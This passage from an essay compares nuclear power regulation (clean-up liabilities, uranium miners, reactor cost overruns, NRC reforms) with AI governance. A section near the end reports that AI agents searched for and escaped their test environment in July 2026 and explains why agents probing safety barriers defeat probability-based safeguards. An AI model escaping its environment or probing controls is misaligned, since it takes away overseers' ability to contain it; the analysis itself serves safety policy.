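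The state, rather than a private company that later failed, owned Sellafield, ran it for most of its history and set aside almost nothing for its clean-up. From 1990, electricity customers paid a levy that ministers justified partly by the cost of old nuclear plants. The money did not go into a separate fund, and the state-owned generator used much of it to build a new reactor, Sizewell B. Prepayment would have helped here, provided that ministers had no access to the money.

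### The miners

The AEC was practically the only customer for American uranium until the late 1960s. Thousands of men, many of them Navajo, dug it from badly ventilated mines in the Southwest. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas whose decay products lodge in the lungs. Doctors already knew that miners in similar European mines died of lung cancer. The US Public Health Service began studying American miners in 1950, but it agreed not to warn the miners of the danger in order to get into the mines.

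The AEC said its legal authority began only after the ore left the ground, and that safety inside the mines was the states' responsibility. But it also bought the ore and could have required ventilation in its contracts, as it did with safety rules for its own factories. It wanted ore quickly, an early effect of its double mandate. The federal government set no enforceable radon limit for uranium mines until 1967.

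By 1990, white miners in the Public Health Service's study had died of lung cancer nearly six times as often as expected, and Navajo miners more than three times as often. At six times the expected rate, about five in six of the deaths would not have happened without the mines. The miners' families could meet the courts' usual test, a more than 50% chance that the exposure caused the death, unlike the cancer patients in the earlier reactor accident example, but they lost because the government is immune from lawsuits over its policy choices.

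Congress apologised and passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. A miner who had worked long enough underground and had one of the listed diseases received $100,000 without having to prove that mining had caused it. Amendments in 2000 added mill workers and ore haulers. The Act also covered people who lived downwind of nuclear weapons tests, and by the time it lapsed in June 2024 the government had paid over $2.6 billion on all claims.

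Congress revived the Act in July 2025 and extended it to cover work until the end of 1990. Miners who started after 1971 had previously received nothing. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. The new law kept the miners' payment at $100,000, which inflation had cut to less than half its original value. By comparison, people who fell ill from work in the nuclear weapons programme generally get $150,000 plus medical care, according to the Department of Energy.

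These payments do not clean up the mines, and more than 500 abandoned ones remain on Navajo land. Some families built houses out of the waste rock. In July 1979, less than four months after the Three Mile Island accident, a dam at a uranium mill in Church Rock, New Mexico, broke and sent about 94 million gallons of radioactive, acidic water down a river that Navajo herders used for their animals. The spill released more radioactivity than the reactor accident but got far less attention.

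Kerr-McGee, which had mined uranium on Navajo land, moved its old environmental liabilities into a separate company, Tronox, before selling its profitable oil business. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A court found the transfer fraudulent, and in 2014 the buyer of the oil business agreed to pay $5.15 billion, including about $1 billion for some 50 Navajo mines. At many other mines nobody has found a solvent owner, so either the federal government pays for the clean-up or the waste stays where it is. Uranium mills now have to provide financial security for their clean-up before they open. Requiring this of the mines would have been much easier than tracing their owners 50 years later.

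## Cost, delay and the dispute over regulation

Construction costs, unlike most waste and clean-up costs, come before a reactor earns any money, and they largely determine whether anyone builds one. Construction makes up 60 to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), whereas fuel can be 70% of the cost of electricity from gas. American reactors became so expensive that utilities stopped ordering them in the late 1970s, and people still disagree about how much regulators were to blame.

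### Budgets and what became of them

Engineers usually compare plants by overnight cost, which is the cost of construction excluding interest. American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity or less, in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost about nine times as much. Plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s 150 to 200 months was routine, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. For plants begun after 1970, the final overnight cost exceeded the estimate by an average of 241%, equivalent to $3.4 billion for a plant budgeted at $1 billion, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020).

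Utilities cancelled about 120 of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered. The most notorious failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency owned by local public utilities, which set out to build five reactors in the 1970s and finished one. The estimated cost rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion. The agency had sold $2.25 billion of bonds for the last two plants, and local utilities had promised to repay the money even if the plants never ran. In 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the utilities had no authority to make that promise, so the agency defaulted and the bondholders bore the loss. A federal power agency had backed the bonds for the first three plants, and its customers kept paying for the two that were never finished.

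More recent projects have gone little better. Pendleton and colleagues report that the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were seven years late and $17 billion over budget. In 2017 the owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending more than $9 billion. NuScale, a start-up, cancelled six small reactors in Idaho in 2023 because costs rose and too few customers signed up, although it had federal support and was far along in the NRC's review.

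### The price of waiting

Overnight cost hides much of the damage from delay. Take an invented plant with an overnight cost of $6 billion, whose owner borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly. Each year's spending gathers interest until the plant opens, so

cost at opening = yearly spending × (1.08^0.5 + 1.08^1.5 + 1.08^2.5 + …),

with one term for each year of construction.

| Schedule | Interest | Total cost at opening |
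|---|---|---|
| Six years of construction | $1.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Twelve years of construction | $3.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Six years of construction, then four years waiting for permission to run | $4.4 billion | $10.4 billion |

The four-year wait adds more to the cost than six extra years of slow building, because by then the owner has borrowed all the money. In its first year the wait costs about $1.7 million a day. If the owner had waited four years before ordering any concrete, it would have paid almost no extra interest. Regulatory delay therefore does the most harm at the end of a project, and the old American system, in which companies built first and proved safety later, left some of the hardest disputes until then.

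The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire was similar to the case in the last row. Builders finished it in 1986, but Massachusetts, which has towns within ten miles of it, refused to help plan an evacuation. The NRC did not grant the full-power licence until 1990, two years after the main owner went bankrupt.

### France and South Korea

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their argument that the rise in American costs was exceptional. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell continuously. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Two of the three worked at the Institute, which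 campaigns for nuclear power.

Their critics, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), also had a stake in the dispute, because they had written the earlier American and French studies that the new paper challenged. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, they point out that in the modern era only South Korea's costs fell, and that the Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also object to leaving out interest, and say that the French construction programme cost €106 billion rather than €73 billion. But €23 billion of that difference is interest, which overnight costs exclude by definition, so the error in the overnight figure is €10 billion, or about 14%. The critics are right that costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s, but the costs rose at very different speeds, as Lovering and her colleagues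 point out, which would be odd if the technology alone were responsible.

France is the hardest case for the view that regulators and lawsuits drove up American nuclear costs. It had one buyer, standard designs and stable rules, and it built quickly. Yet Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that the last reactors cost about three and a half times as much per megawatt as the first. He called this increase "negative learning". Other economists have since found that French builders did get better at repeating a model, but that costs jumped when EDF moved to a larger and more complicated one.

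South Korea bought foreign reactors first, then settled on a design and built it repeatedly under a single company, which helps explain its low costs. Fraud by suppliers may also have kept costs down. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, and several reactors had to shut while workers replaced the parts. Some of the paperwork that makes American reactors expensive exists to prevent such fraud.

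### The case against the regulators

The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that the cost of American reactors jumped twice, each time after regulators rewrote the rules. The first jump followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, which made the AEC review the environmental effects of its plants. Reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more. The second followed the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors under construction at the time and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

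The second comparison exaggerates the effect of the accident. A reactor begun in 1973 counted as an earlier reactor only if it was finished within six years, so slow projects fell into the later group whatever had delayed them. Still, the rules did change quickly. The number of AEC and NRC regulatory guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. According to an industry association, the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the design work.

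Much of the expense came from rules that changed during construction. Workers had to tear out finished work, and one change often required others to nearby systems. Because nobody knew what the final plant would contain, utilities hired builders on contracts that paid whatever the work cost, which gave the builders little reason to economise. Late changes have continued. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of its design, the NRC required the company to strengthen the building around the Vogtle reactors against aircraft.

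Quality control is the other main complaint. When two parts got in each other's way at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the crew had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing before fixing it. This happened thousands of times, and each time the crew had to set up work elsewhere while they waited. The builders also recorded where every foot of safety-related wire went. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of structural steel, although the reinforcing bars are the same as in any other building.

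Some of the cost and delay came from addressing real hazards. Designers had ignored earthquakes until someone proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault, and the rules requiring cables to be separated were a response to a fire at Browns Ferry. It is harder to judge whether the public got enough safety for the money. That depends partly on how small doses of radiation affect health.

### Doses too small to detect

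Regulators make the same cautious assumption as the highest Chernobyl estimates, that every dose adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. Specialists call it the linear no-threshold model. In its simplest form,

extra risk of fatal cancer = 0.05 × dose in sieverts.

A dose of 10 millisieverts, about what people receive from natural background radiation in a few years, would then add 5 cancer deaths to the roughly 2,000 expected among 10,000 people. To detect such a small difference reliably, researchers would have to compare about ten million exposed people with ten million others. A smaller study could therefore find no effect even if there is one.

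Evidence on whether low doses of radiation cause cancer is mixed. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported on more than 300,000 nuclear workers in America, Britain and France. Cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers who had received less than the equivalent of 100 millisieverts over their careers, a range in which many critics expect no harm. Researchers found no such rise among about 70,000 residents they followed on the coast of Kerala in India, where the sand is naturally radioactive. Unrecorded differences in smoking might have distorted the result for nuclear workers, and the Kerala study could have missed a small effect.

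Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, defend the linear model of radiation risk. They note that the main international radiation bodies have repeatedly endorsed it, and that competing models lack good human data at low doses. The Breakthrough Institute replies that the NRC is making others pay to prevent harm that nobody has observed.

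The linear model also underlies the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limits. The word "reasonably" means that cost is taken into account. In recent guidance the NRC valued each hundredth of a sievert avoided at $5,200, which comes to about $10 million for each predicted death avoided. That is close to what American agencies pay to save a life elsewhere, so the spending is prudent if the model is right, though it achieves nothing if small doses are harmless.

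But the dispute probably affects construction costs less than the Breakthrough Institute suggests. Backup cooling systems and thick containments exist mainly to prevent large releases, and everybody agrees that large doses kill. Abandoning the linear model would have more effect on evacuation zones, clean-up standards and limits on routine releases.

### Other things that went wrong

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American reactors became more expensive as the industry gained experience, with costs rising 115% each time total capacity doubled. Planners commonly assume that costs fall by 1 to 10% with each doubling. Costs rose even when the same standard design was built repeatedly, and the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four designs they examined.

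A breakdown of the cost of one common Westinghouse plant into 61 items showed that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the plant's own materials, equipment and direct labour. A government database listed regulation among the causes of the rise in indirect costs, along with rework, inadequate preparation time and low morale. In a 1980 survey, craft workers reported losing 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours because other crews were in the way, and nearly 6 hours redoing work.

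For the containment building, the researchers also estimated how much each cause contributed to the rise in cost between 1976 and 2017. Interruptions by safety inspectors and similar staff accounted for about 30% of the increase, redesign and new procedures for another 30%, and worsening performance on site for most of the rest. The Institute for Progress quotes the figure for interruptions as regulation's share of the rise in whole-plant costs, but the calculation covers only the containment building, which is 3 to 4% of a plant's cost. The figure may also understate regulation's share for that building, because the researchers counted some documentation the NRC required as redesign.

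Weak demand was a separate problem. American electricity use grew about 7% a year until 1973, a rate that doubles demand in ten years, and utilities ordered reactors to match. Growth then fell to 2–3% a year. At 2.5%, demand takes 28 years to double, so many of the reactors on order were not needed. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Coal plants also became more expensive in the 1970s, according to What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power*.

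Management made a large difference even under the same regulator. Florida Power & Light began its second St. Lucie reactor in 1977 and finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt, despite the Three Mile Island accident. The most expensive reactors of the period cost more than three times as much. At Vogtle, Westinghouse started building before it had finished the detailed design. The builders also put reinforcing bars in the wrong place, contrary to the NRC's standard, and that error alone delayed the project by six months.

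Regulation clearly raised the cost of building American reactors a great deal, especially when it changed during construction. It does not explain why utilities ordered too many reactors or why St. Lucie was so much cheaper than its contemporaries. About a dozen finished reactors have closed in recent years, mostly because they could not compete with cheap natural gas and not because of construction costs, though Pielke argues that federal rules are also far more lenient on gas than on nuclear power.

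### Deaths from burning something else

Safety rules can cause deaths if they stop a reactor from being built and a utility burns coal instead. At the average death rates given earlier, a reactor that replaces coal avoids about 200 deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, and one that replaces gas avoids about 22. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971.

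Closures give better evidence than such averages because researchers can see what replaced the reactors. After Fukushima, Germany closed much of its nuclear capacity and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the Tennessee Valley, safety problems shut down reactors in 1985, and coal plants replaced their output. Edson Severnini found that air pollution rose near those coal plants and babies born there weighed less.

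The deaths that unbuilt reactors would have prevented are harder to estimate, because demand was weak and many of those reactors would not have replaced existing plants. But if lighter rules had led to 20 more reactors in place of coal, those reactors would have prevented about 3,900 deaths a year. Even on the highest estimate of Chernobyl's deaths, the lighter rules would have had to cause an extra Chernobyl about every 15 years to cancel out that benefit. This is a strong argument for building reactors, but it doesn't show which rules could be safely removed. An NRC commissioner who approves a dangerous plant will have to answer to Congress, while nobody holds the NRC responsible for deaths from coal.

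### What competition did to the owners

For most of the industry's history, state officials set electricity prices to cover a utility's approved costs plus a return on its investment. A utility could therefore profit from an expensive plant, and its shareholders lost little if the plant stood idle for a week. But from the late 1990s, utilities sold some reactors to companies that competed to sell power. At $40 per megawatt-hour, such a company lost $960,000 in sales for each day a one-gigawatt reactor stood idle.

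Davis and Wolfram found that output at these reactors rose by about 10%, mainly because the new owners kept shutdowns short. The sales also gathered many reactors under a few specialised companies, which could spread good practice between plants, so competition may not explain the whole increase.

Critics had feared that owners eager to keep their plants running would neglect safety. Hausman found that they did not, based on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' radiation doses. These measures are less informative about the risk of rare disasters. At Davis-Besse, wanting to keep selling power gave the owner a reason to postpone the inspection that would have found the hole.

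Competition has worked much better for running reactors than for building them. No American company that depends on market prices has completed a new large reactor, and Vogtle's main owner could pass much of the cost overrun on to customers who couldn't switch suppliers.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale and to decide every application to build and run a reactor within 18 months. The order described the linear model and ALARA as unscientific and directed the agency to reconsider them. Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the largest American reactor operator, said at the signing that companies were "answering silly questions", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

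The first big change came in March 2026, when the NRC opened Part 53, an optional licensing route for new kinds of reactor. Congress had asked for it in 2019. Applicants can propose their own measures of risk and rely much more on probabilistic risk assessment, instead of meeting rules written for light-water reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the final version drops the term ALARA and refers to the NRC's general radiation standards instead. Those standards have long included ALARA, so the omission matters mainly if the agency rewrites them too.

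In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from demonstration reactors run by the Energy and Defense departments. Applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that guidance on how to use such data followed on 23 November.

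The hearings rule of 3 November sets strict deadlines. The NRC expects complex cases to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. Neighbours keep the same right to take part, but they must now name the legal requirement that an application breaks. The agency dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to the National Law Review (2026).

Two weeks later the NRC moved to narrow the role of its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee would review only what the law requires, concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues, and no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the change will take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. The NRC estimates savings of about $390,000 a year, less than a quarter of what one day of waiting cost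 the hypothetical plant, so any real benefit would have to come from faster decisions.

#### Faster, with fewer people

Faster licensing can reduce only the delays that licensing causes. The NRC took just under four years to license Vogtle, before most of the money was spent. An 18-month decision would have saved up to two and a half years, but the project's seven-year delay came later, during construction. Stable rules might help more. A wholesale revision makes rules less stable for a while, although loosening a rule seldom forces builders to redo finished work.

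The agency is also losing the people who would have to meet the deadlines. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced staff had left and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more jobs. The AEC had a similar problem in the late 1960s, when its caseload grew much faster than its staff.

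#### Is the NRC still independent?

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the White House has ended the NRC's independence. An order of February 2025 gave the president's budget office oversight of the agency's rules, and Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to consult the Energy and Defense departments about radiation limits. When Trump signed the second order, the White House said it would not remove any commissioners. Three weeks later he dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

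The Energy Department now authorises some pilot reactors that need no NRC licence. It therefore both promotes nuclear power and judges its safety, an arrangement Congress ended in 1974. If the reactors' makers later seek a commercial licence, the NRC will concentrate on whatever is new. The NRC says it still reviews every application independently and that the October rule changes no safety requirement, which is formally true. Supporters of the changes can also fairly say that voters elected a president who promised more reactors, and that an agency which had approved only two new plants under its 1989 framework needed a push.

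### A warning for both sides of the AI debate

People who fear overregulation of AI often cite nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen says that obstructing nuclear power was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime, and argues that slowing AI will cause deaths too. The deaths from coal show he is right to count what a society loses by refusing a technology. But researchers know roughly how many people die per unit of coal power, and nobody has a comparable figure for delaying an AI model.

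His example also implies that, if the rules that followed Three Mile Island ruined the industry, preventing the accident would have been worth far more to it than any later deregulation. To prevent the accident, Babcock & Wilcox only had to pass on its own engineer's warning. AI companies that want light regulation have a similar interest in avoiding a first disaster, including one caused by a competitor.

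Guerra and Khlaaf give the opposite warning, that governments are using a supposed AI race to discard safety standards so that reactors can power data centres. They also object to AI companies investing in the reactor firms that will supply them, and to using language models to write licence applications, where a small error could have serious results. Their best argument is that weaker rules would add risk without supplying the electricity in time, because AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028 and reactors usually take 10 to 20 years to develop. Their claim that the public gets no clear benefit in return is less convincing, because a reactor that powers a data centre may replace a gas plant and will probably outlast the present demand for AI.

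Delay would be expensive for AI developers too. If $10 billion worth of chips lose their value over five years, each idle day costs their owner about $5.5 million, over three times the daily interest on the hypothetical reactor. But a developer waiting for permission to train or release one model can use the chips for other work, whereas Seabrook's owners had no other use for a finished reactor.

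## How far the comparison with AI holds

Each proposal to copy a nuclear mechanism for AI has its own problems, but some differences between the two technologies would affect every mechanism. Most critics who raise these differences have the bomb in mind, while supporters of the comparison mean several different things by it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, while Sam Altman has suggested a version of the NRC. AI developers sell a product every day, as do utilities, which sell electricity under a licence, whereas states guard their bombs and hope never to use them. Some objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons therefore don't apply to comparing it with power stations.

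### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works on AI that also used nuclear terms, and checked their reference lists. She kept 43 that drew on nuclear history or theory and made recommendations for AI, and sorted them by the problem they addressed.

One group of studies covers the early years of a powerful technology. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. She judged his success limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's heavy security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because secrecy would not keep their rivals far enough behind. Another group covers strategy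 between rival states. A model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that safety research can raise the risk if it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner. A third group proposes international institutions. The last group, which Hatz describes as fairly new and quite optimistic, covers safety regulation within a country and is the most concerned with civil nuclear power.

She mainly argues that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies are not very similar. It supplies concepts such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which each country could sabotage the other's AI projects, so neither tries to dominate. It also draws attention to policies that failed. And it makes international ownership or similar ideas for AI chips seem less absurd, because in 1946 governments seriously discussed putting all dangerous nuclear plants under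 international ownership.

Hatz is more convincing about concepts and bold ideas than about warnings. A past failure is a useful warning only if its cause is also present in AI. The AEC's double mandate is a useful warning because an agency told to both promote and regulate AI would face the same conflict between the two jobs. The Baruch Plan is a weaker warning if the leading AI countries are nearly level, since it failed partly because only one side had the bomb. Her selection of works also somewhat favours her conclusion, because people who think the comparison is useless have little reason to base recommendations on it, although many of the 43 works do criticise particular nuclear models.

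Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right governance model depends on how AI develops. If AI can do serious and widespread harm, takes large resources to build and relies on equipment that inspectors can monitor, an international system like the nuclear one may suit it. If it poses little risk, the internet's light governance may be enough. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests following the governance of genetic engineering, and he advises caution about copying the rules for encryption. However, an AI system can move between these categories. One that only a few companies can afford to train this year may be cheap to reproduce a few years later, and a regulator would have to prepare for both situations.

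### Companies got there first

In 1954, American utilities needed the government's fuel, data and permission to enter the nuclear business, so Congress could set the terms. A legislature that introduces AI licences, by contrast, has to restrict what rich companies already do. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval reprinted in Russian, these companies have strong commercial incentives and develop AI faster than states can regulate it.

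In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She thinks the comparison rightly highlights the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Gibbons points out that AI executives answer to investors and seem to face few consequences when they neglect their public promises. She wants regulation that covers every company.

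Civil nuclear power is a partial precedent for governing private AI companies. The head of a nuclear utility, like the head of an AI company, has no democratic mandate, but cannot start a reactor without a licence. Governments can also license industries they did not create. American companies were building aircraft long before Congress required federal certificates in 1926, and drug companies could sell new medicines without showing the government any safety evidence until 1938. When an industry begins in private hands, a licensing law is harder to pass and inspectors are expensive to hire. Once the law exists, regulating a private AI company need not be very different from regulating a private utility.

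### Software that anyone can copy

Licensing, insurance and inspection all depend on knowing where the dangerous object is and who is responsible for it. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea* notes, in its account of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, that AI models can be copied, transferred and adapted. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it may have thousands of operators, and no regulator can recall it. The essay, as quoted by Gibbons, finds nothing in the world of nuclear weapons like the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". The nearest equivalent in civil nuclear energy is probably a 1955 conference in Geneva, where governments published detailed data on reactors and on extracting plutonium. Governments could not withdraw that data either, but anyone who wanted to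 use it still needed a reactor.

The US attempt to restrict encryption shows how hard it can be to control software alone. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe. By 2000 the government had abandoned most of the controls.

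Defenders of the comparison reply that AI needs far more equipment than the encryption program PGP did. Sastry and colleagues, in work that Hatz reviews, and Belfield both argue that governments can control AI chips. Mauricio Baker thinks that checking chips could make AI treaties about as verifiable as past nuclear ones. Vermeer finds that controls on information are often necessary but rarely sufficient, and that effective systems focus on physical assets.

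This reply works better for training a model than for running a stolen one. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each taking up one byte, would fill 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. To run it at a useful speed, a thief might need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Buying them at $25,000 each would cost $325,000, which would deter most individuals but not a criminal gang. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost $39 an hour. Chip controls would therefore have to cover rented computing power as well as sales, and a developer's security would matter at least as much as the controls. Sastry and colleagues accept that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

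### One main use, or hundreds

American power reactors all do roughly the same job and pose roughly the same dangers to people nearby, so one agency can write one list of accidents for all of them. A single AI model may both advise doctors and write software for banks. A regulator approving the model before release could not foresee every use and would know less about medicine than a medical regulator does. Horowitz (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, therefore warns that the nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

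Some American states already restrict how AI is used. In 2025 Illinois prohibited AI systems from providing therapy, and since January 2026 it has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants and workers.

Like AI, nuclear technology has many uses, and governments don't regulate them all as they do power stations. Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, factories use it to measure the thickness of steel, and many household smoke detectors contain a little of it. Since 1959 Congress has let the federal regulator hand much of this regulation to the states, which now license most of these hospitals and factories. Smoke detector owners don't need a licence. AI regulation could have similar levels, with a central regulator for the most capable models and existing agencies for their uses.

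This answers most of Horowitz's objection, since rules for sectors can coexist with rules for models. But no one can turn a smoke detector into a reactor, while a model that helps students with homework may also help someone break into a computer. The strict rules would therefore have to depend on the model's abilities rather than on what a customer buys it for, and some of the burden would fall on many harmless customers.

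### Years to decide, months to replace

The NRC took almost four years to license the two new reactors at Vogtle. A developer that replaced its leading model every four months would go through about 12 models in that time. Insurers would also struggle, because each model's claims record would be out of date before they could use it. Treaties are even slower than licensing. Hatz suggests that AI may change so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history shifts before researchers can finish studying it.

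Nuclear technology also advanced quickly at times. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later. In the 1960s, the AEC struggled to keep up with the larger reactor designs that vendors were selling.

The NRC also lets an operator alter its plant or procedures without prior approval if the change stays within set limits. For example, the change may not make an accident more than minimally more likely. The operator must record its reasoning, which inspectors can check later. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's methods and a range of tested abilities, and let the developer update its models freely within that range. This would suit frequent small improvements, but it would not help much with a new model that turned out far more capable than its developer expected, which is the case regulators worry about most.

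A government can also slow the technology's development so that review can keep up. Gibbons suggests giving officials more time by delaying the public release of more capable models and strictly limiting AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Such delays would cost developers money, as they did the owners of Seabrook, and would work less well if competitors abroad did not accept them.

### Systems that look for a way out

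In July 2026, OpenAI's agents searched for a way out of their test environment and escaped. Radioactive steam can leave a reactor through a hole, but it does not search for one. Gibbons argues the agents' escape shows that keeping advanced AI under control will be harder than keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", the American military's standard.

The difference matters to safety arithmetic. Suppose a barrier stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts to get past it. If something tests the barrier only once, the chance of failure is 0.1%. If an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

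1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

An AI agent that learns from each failed attempt would get past safety barriers more often than chance failures would allow. It may also find one weakness that gets it past several barriers at once. A safety case or insurance premium based on how often equipment fails by chance would then be far too optimistic. A developer can also change the system after an inspector has left, by retraining it or connecting it to new tools.

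The best nuclear precedent for this problem comes from plant security. The NRC assumes that intelligent people may attack a plant, and does not try to estimate how often terrorists attack power stations. It specifies what kinds of attackers the guards must be able to defeat, including attackers with help from an employee. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock attack on each plant. AI developers could likewise have skilled people and other AI systems try to break through their controls, and some already do.

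The NRC knows roughly what a human attacker can do, but a regulator may not know what a new AI model can do. A mock attack using last year's model could give false confidence about this year's. Regulators would have to repeat the tests whenever a model's abilities changed, and allow a margin for abilities that nobody had seen yet.

### Disagreement about the danger

By the end of 1945 no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do. AI experts still disagree about whether AI could kill large numbers of people, which makes strict rules harder to justify. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack a "misleadingly simple analogy".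 The article warns that this comparison could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous, and describes nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war.

People agreed about the danger of nuclear bombs but not about the danger of reactors. The AEC and the NRC licensed plants while experts argued over the chance of a meltdown and the effects of small radiation doses. Disagreement about probabilities therefore does not rule out licensing or compulsory insurance. It is a bigger obstacle to treaties, because each government has to believe that the benefits of restraint outweigh the drawbacks.

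The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives examples that cast doubt on nuclear weapons governance. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. China and France both had nuclear weapons but did not join the NPT until 1992. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. These examples are good reasons not to credit inspectors with 81 years without nuclear war, but they have little bearing on whether licensing makes a power station safer.

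### Whether a disaster has to come first

According to the essay, the AI incidents disclosed so far will probably not produce lasting political pressure, because they were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. It argues that AI has not had its equivalent of Hiroshima, and that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

The nuclear record gives some support to both hope and pessimism about governing AI before a disaster. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954 and insurance in 1957, before any American power station had suffered an accident, and governments negotiated the NPT without another nuclear attack after 1945. But improvements to existing oversight often came after something had gone wrong. American utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island, the IAEA gained wider inspection rights after Iraq had deceived it, and Japan made its regulator independent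 after Fukushima. Even the early laws did not come purely from foresight, since Congress passed the 1954 Act nine years after Hiroshima.

Genetic engineering is a better precedent for AI. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had fallen ill. They agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. The biologists mostly worked at universities, needed those grants and expected to resume work soon. AI developers, by contrast, have investors to pay and rivals who may not stop. Drug regulation is perhaps closer to what they would accept. Congress required safety evidence for new medicines in 1938, the year after a poisonous one killed about 100 Americans.

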